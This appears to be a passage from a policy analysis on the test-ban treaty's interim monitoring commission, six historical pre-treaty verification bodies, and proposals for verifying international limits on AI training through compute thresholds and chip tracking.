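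In the Commission's practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026, one team played the inspectors, another played the inspected state, and others played the governments that had requested the inspection. Floyd told Chernenko that Russian experts were taking part. Such practice should make a real inspection work better, but it does not give anyone the right to carry one out.

### The accusation against China

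On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear testing (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said that China had carried out one test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said that China hid its testing by decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory to the test-ban treaty.

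Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event at that time "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the reply five days later in rejecting the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details in a talk recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nur test site at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and that it resembled neither a mining blast nor an earthquake. Makanchi is a primary station in the Commission's monitoring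 network, so the main evidence that Washington made public came from that network.

Floyd then issued a second statement (CTBTO, 2026), saying that the network had in fact detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said both were far below 500 tonnes and that their cause could not be established with confidence from "this data alone". The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart, and Rusten places both events more than 100 km from the northern edge of the test site.

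The two statements are compatible if Floyd's first meant only that nothing looked like a nuclear test. But a government that read it might reasonably have concluded that the network had ruled out a Chinese test, whereas the second left the question open. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, asks why Floyd took more than ten days to mention the two events, and suggests that American officials may have been in touch with the Commission.

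Outside experts could not settle the matter either. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found that the balance of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but a small earthquake can look much the same when only one good station records it. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, saw no "really strong conclusive evidence", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the accusation.

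Decoupling makes the size of any explosion very hard to judge. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the events at 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it was. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70. The table shows the apparent yields multiplied by these factors.

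| Setting of the explosion | Reduction factor | True yield if it looked like 3 tonnes | True yield if it looked like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoupling | 1 | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock, lower estimate | 20 | 60 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock, upper estimate | 40 | 120 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, largest on record | 70 | 210 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

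The middle rows are the most relevant because China carried out its earlier tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock. The signal could therefore have come from a hidden test of several hundred tonnes or from a minor earthquake. The difference matters militarily because the same study found that tests of 100 tonnes to a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs.

If the treaty had been in force and both countries had belonged to it, the United States could have asked China for an explanation or requested an inspection. But Article IV requires at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members to approve an inspection. The United States also made its accusation more than five years after the event, and the radioactive gases that best reveal an underground test decay within weeks or months. An inspection in 2020 might have found something, but one in 2026 probably would not. Osugi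 points out that even after an inspection, the treaty leaves the final judgement to its members.

Floyd and Yeaw drew nearly opposite lessons from the dispute. Floyd said it made entry into force "more urgent now than ever", while Yeaw suggested that the Commission reconsider how it balanced "pursuing entry into force, against detecting or preventing tests". In the ratification condition, the lack of inspections keeps V (the value of the full treaty) well above I (the value of what states already have). The dispute made that difference unusually visible, yet neither the United States nor China moved closer to ratifying.

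### Data that depend on goodwill

The network works only if the states that host its stations keep sending data. On 8 August 2019 an isotope power source exploded at Nyonoksa, a naval test range in northern Russia, and killed seven people. Three of the network's seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded the blast. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data. Russian operators blamed a technical failure. By 13 August stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo had also stopped sending data.

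The explosion was not a nuclear test, and the interruption did not hide it. But data from the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov might have helped other governments work out what had blown up. The failure may have been genuine, although its timing aroused suspicion. Chinese stations also had frequent interruptions that year. Russia and China both later resumed sending data.

Such gaps could still occur if the treaty were in force, but hosts would be legally bound to send the data, and other members would have a formal way to demand an explanation. Members disagree about whether data should be shared routinely before then. If routine sharing stopped, the Commission could still test its equipment, but governments would find it harder to check one another's claims. In the dispute over June 2020, for example, Yeaw's case and NORSAR's doubts both relied on data from the station in Kazakhstan.

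Cooperation has held up fairly well despite these problems. Floyd told Chernenko in November 2026 that Russia was still running its stations and sending their data to Vienna. In April, the CTBTO announced that the United States was close to completing its own part of the network, with an infrasound station in Antarctica. Both governments evidently still see some value in the network, even though relations between them are poor.

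The Commission's finances also depend on goodwill. In 2001, for example, the United States withheld money for inspections. Floyd says the technology exists to improve the network, "albeit at a cost". Reliable detection below half a kiloton could require many more stations, for which members would have to pay considerably more, and one of the main contributors has begun to criticise the system.

### A year of threats to resume testing

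At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, and within days his energy secretary said he did not. President Putin nevertheless ordered his military to develop options for testing, and his defence minister proposed preparing the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. China said it would keep to its moratorium.

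In the same period the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to do so, and 168 voted in favour. The American delegation said its government was not pursuing ratification and so could not support calls for it.

Yeaw repeated in February 2026 that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis, though not with huge explosions in the atmosphere, but said the president had not decided what to do. In *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, Tandon (2026) took him to mean that Washington was ready to carry out small tests of its own.

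On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres under the Nevada desert. NNSA (2026) described this as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that it imitated the method China is accused of using. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

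More than a year after Trump's announcement on nuclear testing, no nuclear power has openly carried out an explosive test. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no steps towards explosive testing in 2026, although he believed the White House was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Russia says it would test if the United States did. In November Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organization (CTBTO), warned the journalist Elena Chernenko of a "domino effect".

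The moratoria have therefore survived a serious threat, but their weakness is now clearer. A president can abandon a moratorium without leaving any treaty. If the test-ban treaty were in force, a member would have to announce and justify its withdrawal before it could lawfully test.

The American case for testing is based on concern about explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. Yeaw quoted a former head of Sandia National Laboratories, who told senators before their 1999 vote on the treaty that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if rivals tested in secret while it did not. This argument against ratification is now used against the moratorium, whose supporters find it harder to answer without the treaty's inspections.

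### Signs that the interim has become permanent

The Commission turned 30 on 19 November 2026. Its technical working group is drawing up a maintenance plan that would run until the Commission is 52 years old. In March 2026, the Commission was still signing an agreement with Côte d'Ivoire for stations there.

Governments may still expect the treaty to enter into force. The Commission would need to replace ageing equipment even if that were close, and spending might have continued for thirty years only because preparation has taken much longer than anyone intended.

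The treaty's supporters have changed what they ask for, which is better evidence of entrenchment. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed that the nuclear powers take voluntary steps to show they were not conducting banned tests at their test sites. Some governments dismissed the idea as premature, presumably because they still expected the treaty's own inspections. By September 2026 Kimball was saying such measures were needed "perhaps even more urgently" than the missing ratifications.

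The leading proposal concerns subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The nuclear powers agree that the treaty allows these experiments, but outside observers can find them hard to distinguish from very small nuclear tests. Iran complained at a session of the Commission that such American experiments undermined confidence in verification, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

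In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Rusten explains that standard neutron-measuring equipment could show whether a chain reaction was self-sustaining. Rusten wants the five nuclear powers to develop such methods together, with help from independent scientists or the Commission. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that "voluntary steps could be taken" while the treaty is not in force.

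Supporters have responded to a weakness in the interim arrangement by proposing another interim measure. Critics can see a pattern in this, because if the measure works, governments will have one less reason to want the treaty.

Supporters reply that the danger is immediate, because suspicion about one small explosion could set off a round of testing long before the hold-outs ratify. They also still want ratification. Rusten wants the United States and China to ratify in tandem and Russia to ratify again. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, says that the treaty's full benefits depend on entry into force. Mutual observation might even help ratification, because it could raise confidence about the very small tests that the network cannot identify.

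But observers would see only the experiments that a host chose to show them. They could not investigate a suspicious event elsewhere, such as the one in June 2020. Governments would still need the treaty's inspections for that, so mutual observation could replace only part of what entry into force would bring.

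## What happened to other technical bodies set up before a binding agreement

The stalled test ban treaty alone cannot show whether its technical body slowed it down, so this section compares it with six other cases. Governments went on to agree or ratify a treaty in three of them, and in the other three they never did or took decades. Because the selection deliberately includes failures, the even split does not show how often such bodies succeed.

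The six cases also vary in kind. One was a pair of joint experiments rather than a standing body, and another was a trade agreement that had little to do with verification. But in each case, governments started running an arrangement before the agreement it served was in force.

### Twenty years of seismology before a treaty text

The Geneva disarmament conference had no test-ban text to discuss when it created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Sweden had proposed the group, and fifteen years later a Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired its 32nd session (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

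The members designed and tested a system for pooling seismic records from many countries. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists three international trials. The first took place in 1984, and the third, held during the treaty talks, was a full-scale test of what became the seismic part of the Commission's network. Governments limited how far the work could go. For its first ten years, the group planned for countries to routinely exchange only brief measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In August 1986, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings themselves.

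The group lasted partly because it had long mandates and chose its own leaders. It also didn't depend on progress in Geneva, because national laboratories did most of the work between sessions.

Negotiations began in January 1994, seventeen and a half years after the group's creation. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) notes that 156 states had backed the negotiating mandate at the United Nations the month before, and that the mandate required negotiators to take the group's work into account.

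But the group's results had been available for years by then, and the change was political. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a one-year halt to testing in October 1991 and that France halted testing the following April. In September 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium, allowed at most 15 further tests after that, and required an end to testing after 1996 unless another country tested. It also told the next administration to report on preparations for new test-ban talks.

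The network's design gives a rough idea of how much the group mattered. Of the network's four technologies, only seismology had two decades of preparation behind it. Experts on underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces joined much later, yet the negotiators settled those three parts within about two and a half years. That suggests they could have produced a treaty without the long preparation. But they modelled the other three parts on the seismic one, which also accounts for more than half of the planned stations. The group probably saved the negotiators time and arguments over design. There is little sign that it made the talks start sooner, and the resulting treaty is still not in force.

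### An experiment and a sixteen-year-old treaty

In one case a demonstration of verification did come shortly before ratification, and the doubters were in the US Senate. On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the negotiators wrote the treaty in five weeks. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for nuclear explosions used in mining or excavation.

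The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In 1976 they agreed to observe the limit in the meantime, and over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of some past tests, so that seismologists could calibrate their estimates, but only after ratification. American senators hesitated to ratify it because the estimates were uncertain, and the estimates stayed uncertain partly because the data had not arrived. Meanwhile, the two governments kept to the treaty's limit without the agreed means of checking it. Test-ban signatories today, by contrast, have monitoring but no binding limit.

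The uncertainty was real but easy to exaggerate. American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this meant that 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Van der Vink and Paine show how combining independent methods narrows the range. If each method has an uncertainty factor K, then n methods together have a factor of

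F = K^(1/√n)

With K = 2, two methods give a factor of about 1.6 and three give about 1.5. A country also could not count on errors in its favour, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing within the limit.

From 1981 to 1990, the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the accusations on a geological correction that was only about half as large as the data suggested. The Air Force's scientific advisers had chosen that correction in 1977 to avoid underestimating the size of Soviet tests, but this made overestimates more common.

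At their December 1987 summit, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), this Joint Verification Experiment would help them agree on verification measures, which would allow both treaties to be ratified. The United States favoured CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the final deal permitted either method, and that any method proven accurate would go into the treaties' verification rules.

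The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In Nevada, the American cable measured a yield of roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the 150-kiloton limit. Readings from distant Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, indicated 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test had stayed below the limit.

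Even so, the experiment moved the negotiations along. In December the White House (1988) reported significant progress on the verification rules, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed them in June 1990. The rules allowed on-site yield measurements for tests above 50 kilotons and inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate unanimously consented to ratifying both treaties on 25 September, and they entered into force on 11 December.

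The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) supports the view that verification had been the obstacle. It says the Senate had withheld consent because monitoring from outside the Soviet Union was inadequate and there was concern about violations. It judged the new measures sufficient. Better knowledge of the geology and calibration against on-site measurements had also lowered estimates of Soviet yields enough for the committee to rule out any major past violation. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also attributes the delay to concerns about verification.

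Van der Vink and Paine think the delay had more to do with a dispute inside the American government over whether limits on testing were desirable. President Carter withdrew the treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions that made one harder to reach. The Reagan and Bush administrations feared that quick ratification would lead to pressure for tighter limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban, but the paper's best evidence comes from the other side. A former deputy assistant secretary of defence, who had just left the Reagan administration, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The method cannot detect secret tests because it needs a hole dug beforehand. Time spent on it, the former official wrote, would help "stave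 off demands for the more constraining comprehensive test ban".

Both accounts can be true. By December 1987 the two governments had already decided to make ratification possible, and the experiment helped remove the remaining technical objection. Ratifying also required neither to stop anything it was still doing, since both had kept to the limit for years. In the ratification condition, c was low, and with only two states p was close to 1, so a rise in q could decide whether they ratified. The comprehensive test ban has none of these advantages, because it would require the United States to give up testing for good, and the treaty would still lack ratifications from eight other states.

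The same technical work may have delayed the larger ban. When the Bush administration sent the two treaties to the Senate, it said that no further limits could be considered until it had implemented the treaties for an undefined period. If this was a delaying tactic, it did not work for long, because Congress imposed its moratorium two years later. By then the Soviets, and after them the Russians, had monitored only two American tests under the new rules, and the Americans never monitored any in return.

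### The chemical weapons deadline

The Preparatory Commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention resembled the test-ban Commission in most ways. States signed the convention in January 1993, and the Preparatory Commission began work in The Hague the next month. It was open to every signatory, and it drafted inspection procedures and trained inspectors for the permanent organisation.

The rule for ending the interim was different. The Chemical Weapons Convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, regardless of which states had ratified. Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 started the 180-day period. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that neither the United States nor Russia, the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified.

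The US Senate received the treaty on 23 November 1993, according to its *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. It was due to vote on 12 September 1996, and supporters seemed to have well over the two-thirds majority they needed. But Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, intervened against the treaty, and the vote did not take place. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline* shows that the Senate moved quickly once the treaty was about to take effect without the United States. On 17 April 1997, Senate leaders agreed to vote on 24 April. Dole announced his support on 23 April, and Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, announced his on the day of the vote.

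The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The government deposited its ratification on 25 April. The Arms Control Association described this as last-minute action that made the United States an original party. The treaty took effect four days later (Herby 1997, *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*).

A government that stayed out of the treaty would have had no vote in the new organisation, which would not have employed its citizens as inspectors, and the treaty would have restricted its trade in certain chemicals. The preparatory body would also have closed, so a government that had only signed the treaty could not have kept taking part in decisions through it.

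A rule like this changes p and I in the ratification condition, p(qV − I) + r > c. Once enough other states have joined, the treaty starts whether or not this state ratifies. Its own ratification then determines whether it receives the treaty's benefits, so p is 1 whatever any other hold-out does. I falls to the value of whatever the state could keep as an outsider. In the critics' example, the state valued the treaty at 9, after allowing for doubts about verification, and the interim services at 6. The difference of 3 was below its cost of 4. If what it could keep as an outsider is worth only 1, the left side becomes 9 − 1 = 8 and the state ratifies.

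More than the deadline had changed since September. The presidential election was over, senators had obtained their 28 conditions, and supporters had campaigned hard. Two contributors to a Stimson Center essay collection had spent the months before the vote coordinating that campaign. Without the deadline, it is hard to explain why the Senate held the treaty for 41 months and then voted five days before it took effect, though the Senate might have approved it sometime in 1997 anyway.

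Russia missed the same date and ratified that November, about six months late. That was still very quick compared with the states that have held out on the test ban.

The pressure on the Senate came from a rule in the treaty, which negotiators had written before the preparatory body existed. The body's work meant inspections could begin promptly, which probably made the deadline more believable, but none of this is evidence that it won votes.

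### A trade agreement that stayed provisional for 47 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known case of an interim arrangement that stayed in place after plans for the permanent institution failed. Governments negotiated it in 1947 while planning an International Trade Organization. They wanted to start cutting tariffs at once, so eight of them agreed to apply the agreement provisionally from 1 January 1948. That March, 53 countries signed the Havana Charter, which would have created the organisation.

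The charter never entered into force, although after the first year it needed only 20 ratifications. Few governments wanted a trade organisation without the United States, and most waited to see what Congress would do. American business groups disliked the charter, some because it allowed too many exceptions to free trade and others because it went too far. In December 1950 the Truman administration said it would not ask Congress again to approve it.

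By then the provisional agreement was already delivering tariff cuts, the part of the plan that American negotiators had wanted most. That fits the argument that an interim arrangement can replace a fuller one. If the United States had needed the charter to get the tariff cuts, the charter's supporters in Washington would have had a much stronger case. But Congress had other reasons to be sceptical of the charter, and without the provisional agreement, governments might have ended up with neither the charter nor the tariff cuts.

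The Havana conference set up an interim commission to prepare for the International Trade Organization, and the commission's small secretariat went on to serve the GATT for decades.

A permanent body, the World Trade Organization, eventually replaced the provisional arrangement. It began work on 1 January 1995, after eight rounds of negotiations, with stronger rules for settling disputes than GATT's. Members agreed that the old GATT would end a year later, so a country that stayed out of the new organisation would lose its existing benefits. The chemical weapons treaty had included a similar threat.

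The GATT is an imperfect guide to the Commission because it was binding on the countries that applied it, though it exempted older laws that conflicted with parts of it. States that observe a testing moratorium have no such obligation. The GATT could therefore constrain governments much more during its 47 years than a monitoring network can.

### The experts on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In September 1991 its members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, from declarations and satellite images to on-site inspections. It concluded that none would be enough alone but that some could strengthen confidence, especially in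 combination.

This helped start negotiations. In September 1994, a year after the experts finished, the members agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who later ran the test-ban Commission, chaired the talks and in early 2001 offered a complete compromise text. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. A conference that December broke up after the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and there is still no protocol.

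The experts had not settled whether compliance could be verified, and the talks later failed on that question. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small stock of germs can grow into a large one within days. Several countries held practice inspections, but unlike the Nevada experiment, these could not produce a figure to compare with a legal limit, so governments that doubted verification in 1991 could still doubt it ten years later.

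Better science might not have saved the protocol. Some developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which the United States and several allies refused to accept. The American administration that took office in January 2001 also had little enthusiasm for new arms control treaties. The case shows that an expert group can lead to negotiations without much improving their chances of success.

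### Disarmament verification with no treaty in view

The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014. It has never had a treaty text to work towards. More than 25 countries take part, most of them without nuclear weapons. They study how inspectors could confirm, without learning how to build a warhead, that a government has dismantled one. One method uses an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether the radiation matches the expected pattern.

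Twelve years of this work have not led to negotiations on dismantling warheads. In 2017 governments did conclude a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its negotiators left most of the details of verifying disarmament for later, so they evidently did not think they had to solve the technical problems first.

Critics of such projects, many of them in campaign groups and countries without nuclear weapons, see them as a way to delay disarmament. A nuclear power can point to its research on dismantling warheads while it builds new ones. The former American official's remark about CORRTEX shows that governments sometimes value technical work because it uses up time. But his remark was about another project a quarter of a century earlier, so it is not evidence of why governments joined the partnership.

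Supporters of scientific work on verifying nuclear disarmament cite the group of seismologists that met from 1976 to 1996 as a precedent. VERTIC (2019), a London group that researches verification, proposed a multilateral group of scientific experts on disarmament modelled on it. VERTIC planned consultations in four regions, partly to inform a separate group of governmental experts that the UN General Assembly had requested by 175 votes to none. *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes how Brazil and Norway were seeking support in June 2024 for another expert group within the United Nations. The centre says this proposal followed nearly two decades of scientific work on the subject.

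Although a critic can fairly say that each expert group has led to a request for another, twelve years is too soon to call the partnership a failure. The seismologists' group was twelve years old in 1988, and test-ban talks were still more than five years away.

### Comparing the six cases

The table shows the years from the start of each body's work to the next binding agreement, or to late 2026 for the two bodies that have none.

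| Case | Kind of body | Years to a binding step | Entry-into-force rule | What states got without joining a treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Expert group before talks | 20 to an agreed text, which is not yet binding | 44 named states | Shared designs and trial data | Its design became part of the test-ban treaty |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Two experiments after signature | 2 (16 from signature) | Both states | Mutual observance of the 150-kiloton limit | Treaty in force in 1990 |
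| Chemical weapons Preparatory Commission, 1993–1997 | Preparatory commission after signature | 4 | Any 65 states, plus 180 days | A seat for signatories until entry into force | Treaty in force in 1997 |
| GATT, 1948–1995 | Provisional trade agreement | 47 | 20 states, after the charter's first year | Tariff cuts and a negotiating forum | Planned organisation failed; another replaced it |
| VEREX, 1992–1993 | Expert group under an existing treaty | None in 34 | No protocol adopted | The experts' findings | Protocol talks collapsed in 2001 |
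| Disarmament verification partnership, since 2014 | Standing technical body without a text | None in 12 | No treaty text | Shared methods and exercises | Work continues |

A rival explanation is that the bodies made no difference, and governments merely created some of them when agreement was already near. Four of the six cases fit this well. In the two quick successes, the chemical weapons treaty had already been signed and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty already had the backing of both governments. Agreement was remote when the seismologists and the disarmament partnership began work. The seismologists waited twenty years for a treaty text, and the partnership still doesn't have one.

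The other two cases fit less well. The trade charter looked close to completion in 1948, and the biological weapons experts started work when cooperation increased at the end of the Cold War. The test-ban Commission also began in promising conditions, with a finished text that most of the world was signing. The United States rejected all three agreements, and each needed its participation, either because the treaty required its ratification or because the other countries considered it indispensable. Each of the successes came after or alongside American consent. In this small sample, the American decision predicts the result better than any feature of the technical body. Cases from other regions, or treaties in which the United States has little interest, might show a different pattern.

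In two cases, states took the binding step when they were about to lose the benefits of the interim arrangement. The chemical weapons commission closed when the treaty began, and members of the old trade agreement ended it after founding the new organisation. Neither the test-ban Commission nor the disarmament partnership is close to such an end. But states ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty without a deadline, so a deadline is not essential, and two cases are too few to show that one is usually enough.

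Reserving an interim body's data for states that ratify, as the critics' argument suggests, can also make ratification less likely. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty reserved the most useful data for ratification, which mainly kept doubts about verification alive. In the earlier examples, the left side was only 3 both for a state that received nothing and doubted verification and for a confident state that already had the interim services, and neither ratified. A state that has seen proof that verification works but does not yet receive the regular service could have q = 0.9 with I close to 0. The left side is then about 9, and the state ratifies. To achieve this, an interim body would have to prove that verification works without providing the regular service, which may be impossible if it has to publish its data to convince anyone.

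### Larger collections of treaties

Six cases are few, but larger collections have the same selection bias. In a 2017 memorandum, the United Nations secretariat reviewed more than 400 bilateral and over 40 multilateral agreements that provided for provisional application. Governments usually register a treaty with the UN only once it is in force, so most of those that stalled never entered the collection. Counting successes in it would therefore overstate how often provisional arrangements become permanent.

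According to the memorandum, many of the larger treaties that governments apply provisionally are agreements on commodities such as cocoa, coffee and timber, which exporting and importing countries renew every few years. A government that expects to ratify the next version has little reason to remain at the provisional stage. The memorandum also distinguishes preparatory commissions from provisional application, because a separate agreement creates them and normally ends when the permanent agreement takes effect.

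In *First report on the provisional application of treaties*, Gómez Robledo (2013) found that states apply treaties provisionally for reasons including urgency, flexibility and a wish to prepare for a treaty that is about to enter into force. He describes the arrangement as generally transitory, but says nothing prevents it from binding a state indefinitely if the parties want that. Ifft sees the interim observance of the 150-kiloton limit as a variation on the same idea. That interim ended in ratification after 14 years, while the trade agreement's lasted 47, so the legal form alone is a poor guide to how long an interim will last.

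Lawyers disagree about whether soft law, meaning written rules that do not bind states, prepares the way for treaties or replaces them. There are examples of both. In 1989 governments adopted a voluntary system under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals needed the importing country's consent, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made it binding. In 1992 governments adopted non-binding principles on forests, and no global forest treaty has followed. The chemicals system was narrow, and governments had used it for nearly a decade before they made it law. The forest principles covered a much wider subject, on which rich and poor countries had already failed to agree. The difference between the subjects could explain the two outcomes even if the voluntary stage had no effect.

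In their paper on cooling the planet with reflective particles, Yahav and colleagues argue that the ability to measure something has often come before the rules. Spy satellites were tracking missiles before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected their use for verification. Radio monitoring began as a way to deal with interference and later became part of international regulation. Ships carried transponders to avoid collisions, and governments later used the signals to enforce fishing and pollution rules.

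In these examples, someone needed the measurements for another purpose and would have paid for them without a treaty. The same is true of seismology, which also serves earthquake research, but much less so of equipment for verifying the dismantling of warheads. The paper presents its precedents as illustrations rather than as a survey. Nearly all of them ended in a working international regime, with the test ban as the main exception. Examples chosen this way can show that measurement sometimes comes before a regime, but not how often no regime follows.

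A better study would cover every technical body set up before a treaty and record how close agreement seemed when each was founded. It would have to include the expert groups that met a few times, wrote a report and disbanded. Those are the hardest to find because few people write about committees that led to nothing.

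## Proposals to build AI verification before an agreement

People who want to verify limits on AI disagree about what governments should do first. Some would negotiate a treaty that creates its own inspectors. Others would start with research and trial checks, so that the methods are ready if governments later want a treaty. Meanwhile, governments have created bodies that test or study AI, but not to prepare for a treaty.

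### A treaty that creates its own inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think developers are not on course to make such systems safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council, and a technical body would coordinate verification.

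The draft treaty limits training, the computation that gives an AI model its abilities, by counting arithmetic operations. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size.

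Inspectors would check compliance with the limits by tracking chips. The most advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a narrow supply chain. Treaty members would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

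Rough arithmetic shows why that number is so small. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. But eight such groups, linked without losing any speed, would reach 10²⁴ in about three months. A cheat could therefore break the main limit with 128 chips if inspectors failed to notice that the groups were working together.

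A technical body set up only with the treaty cannot replace it beforehand, but negotiators would have to trust methods that nobody had tried between rivals. American senators faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, because data that might have reassured them would not be available until ratification. Scher and colleagues want some of the preparation done before a treaty. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, but they suggest immediate steps and a staged build-up so that measures are ready when leaders decide to act.

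### Research and practice checks first

Governments could also test verification before they agree on what to limit. The closest nuclear precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed the treaty it was meant to help verify, so they knew exactly what they had to measure.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say progress could come from investment, pilot projects and red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat a method. They think this work will decide whether governments one day find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) go a little further and suggest that effective verification could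 be "a catalyst for international agreements", as it has been before. Aaron Scher is also a lead author of the draft treaty, so he evidently sees no conflict between developing verification methods and calling for a treaty.

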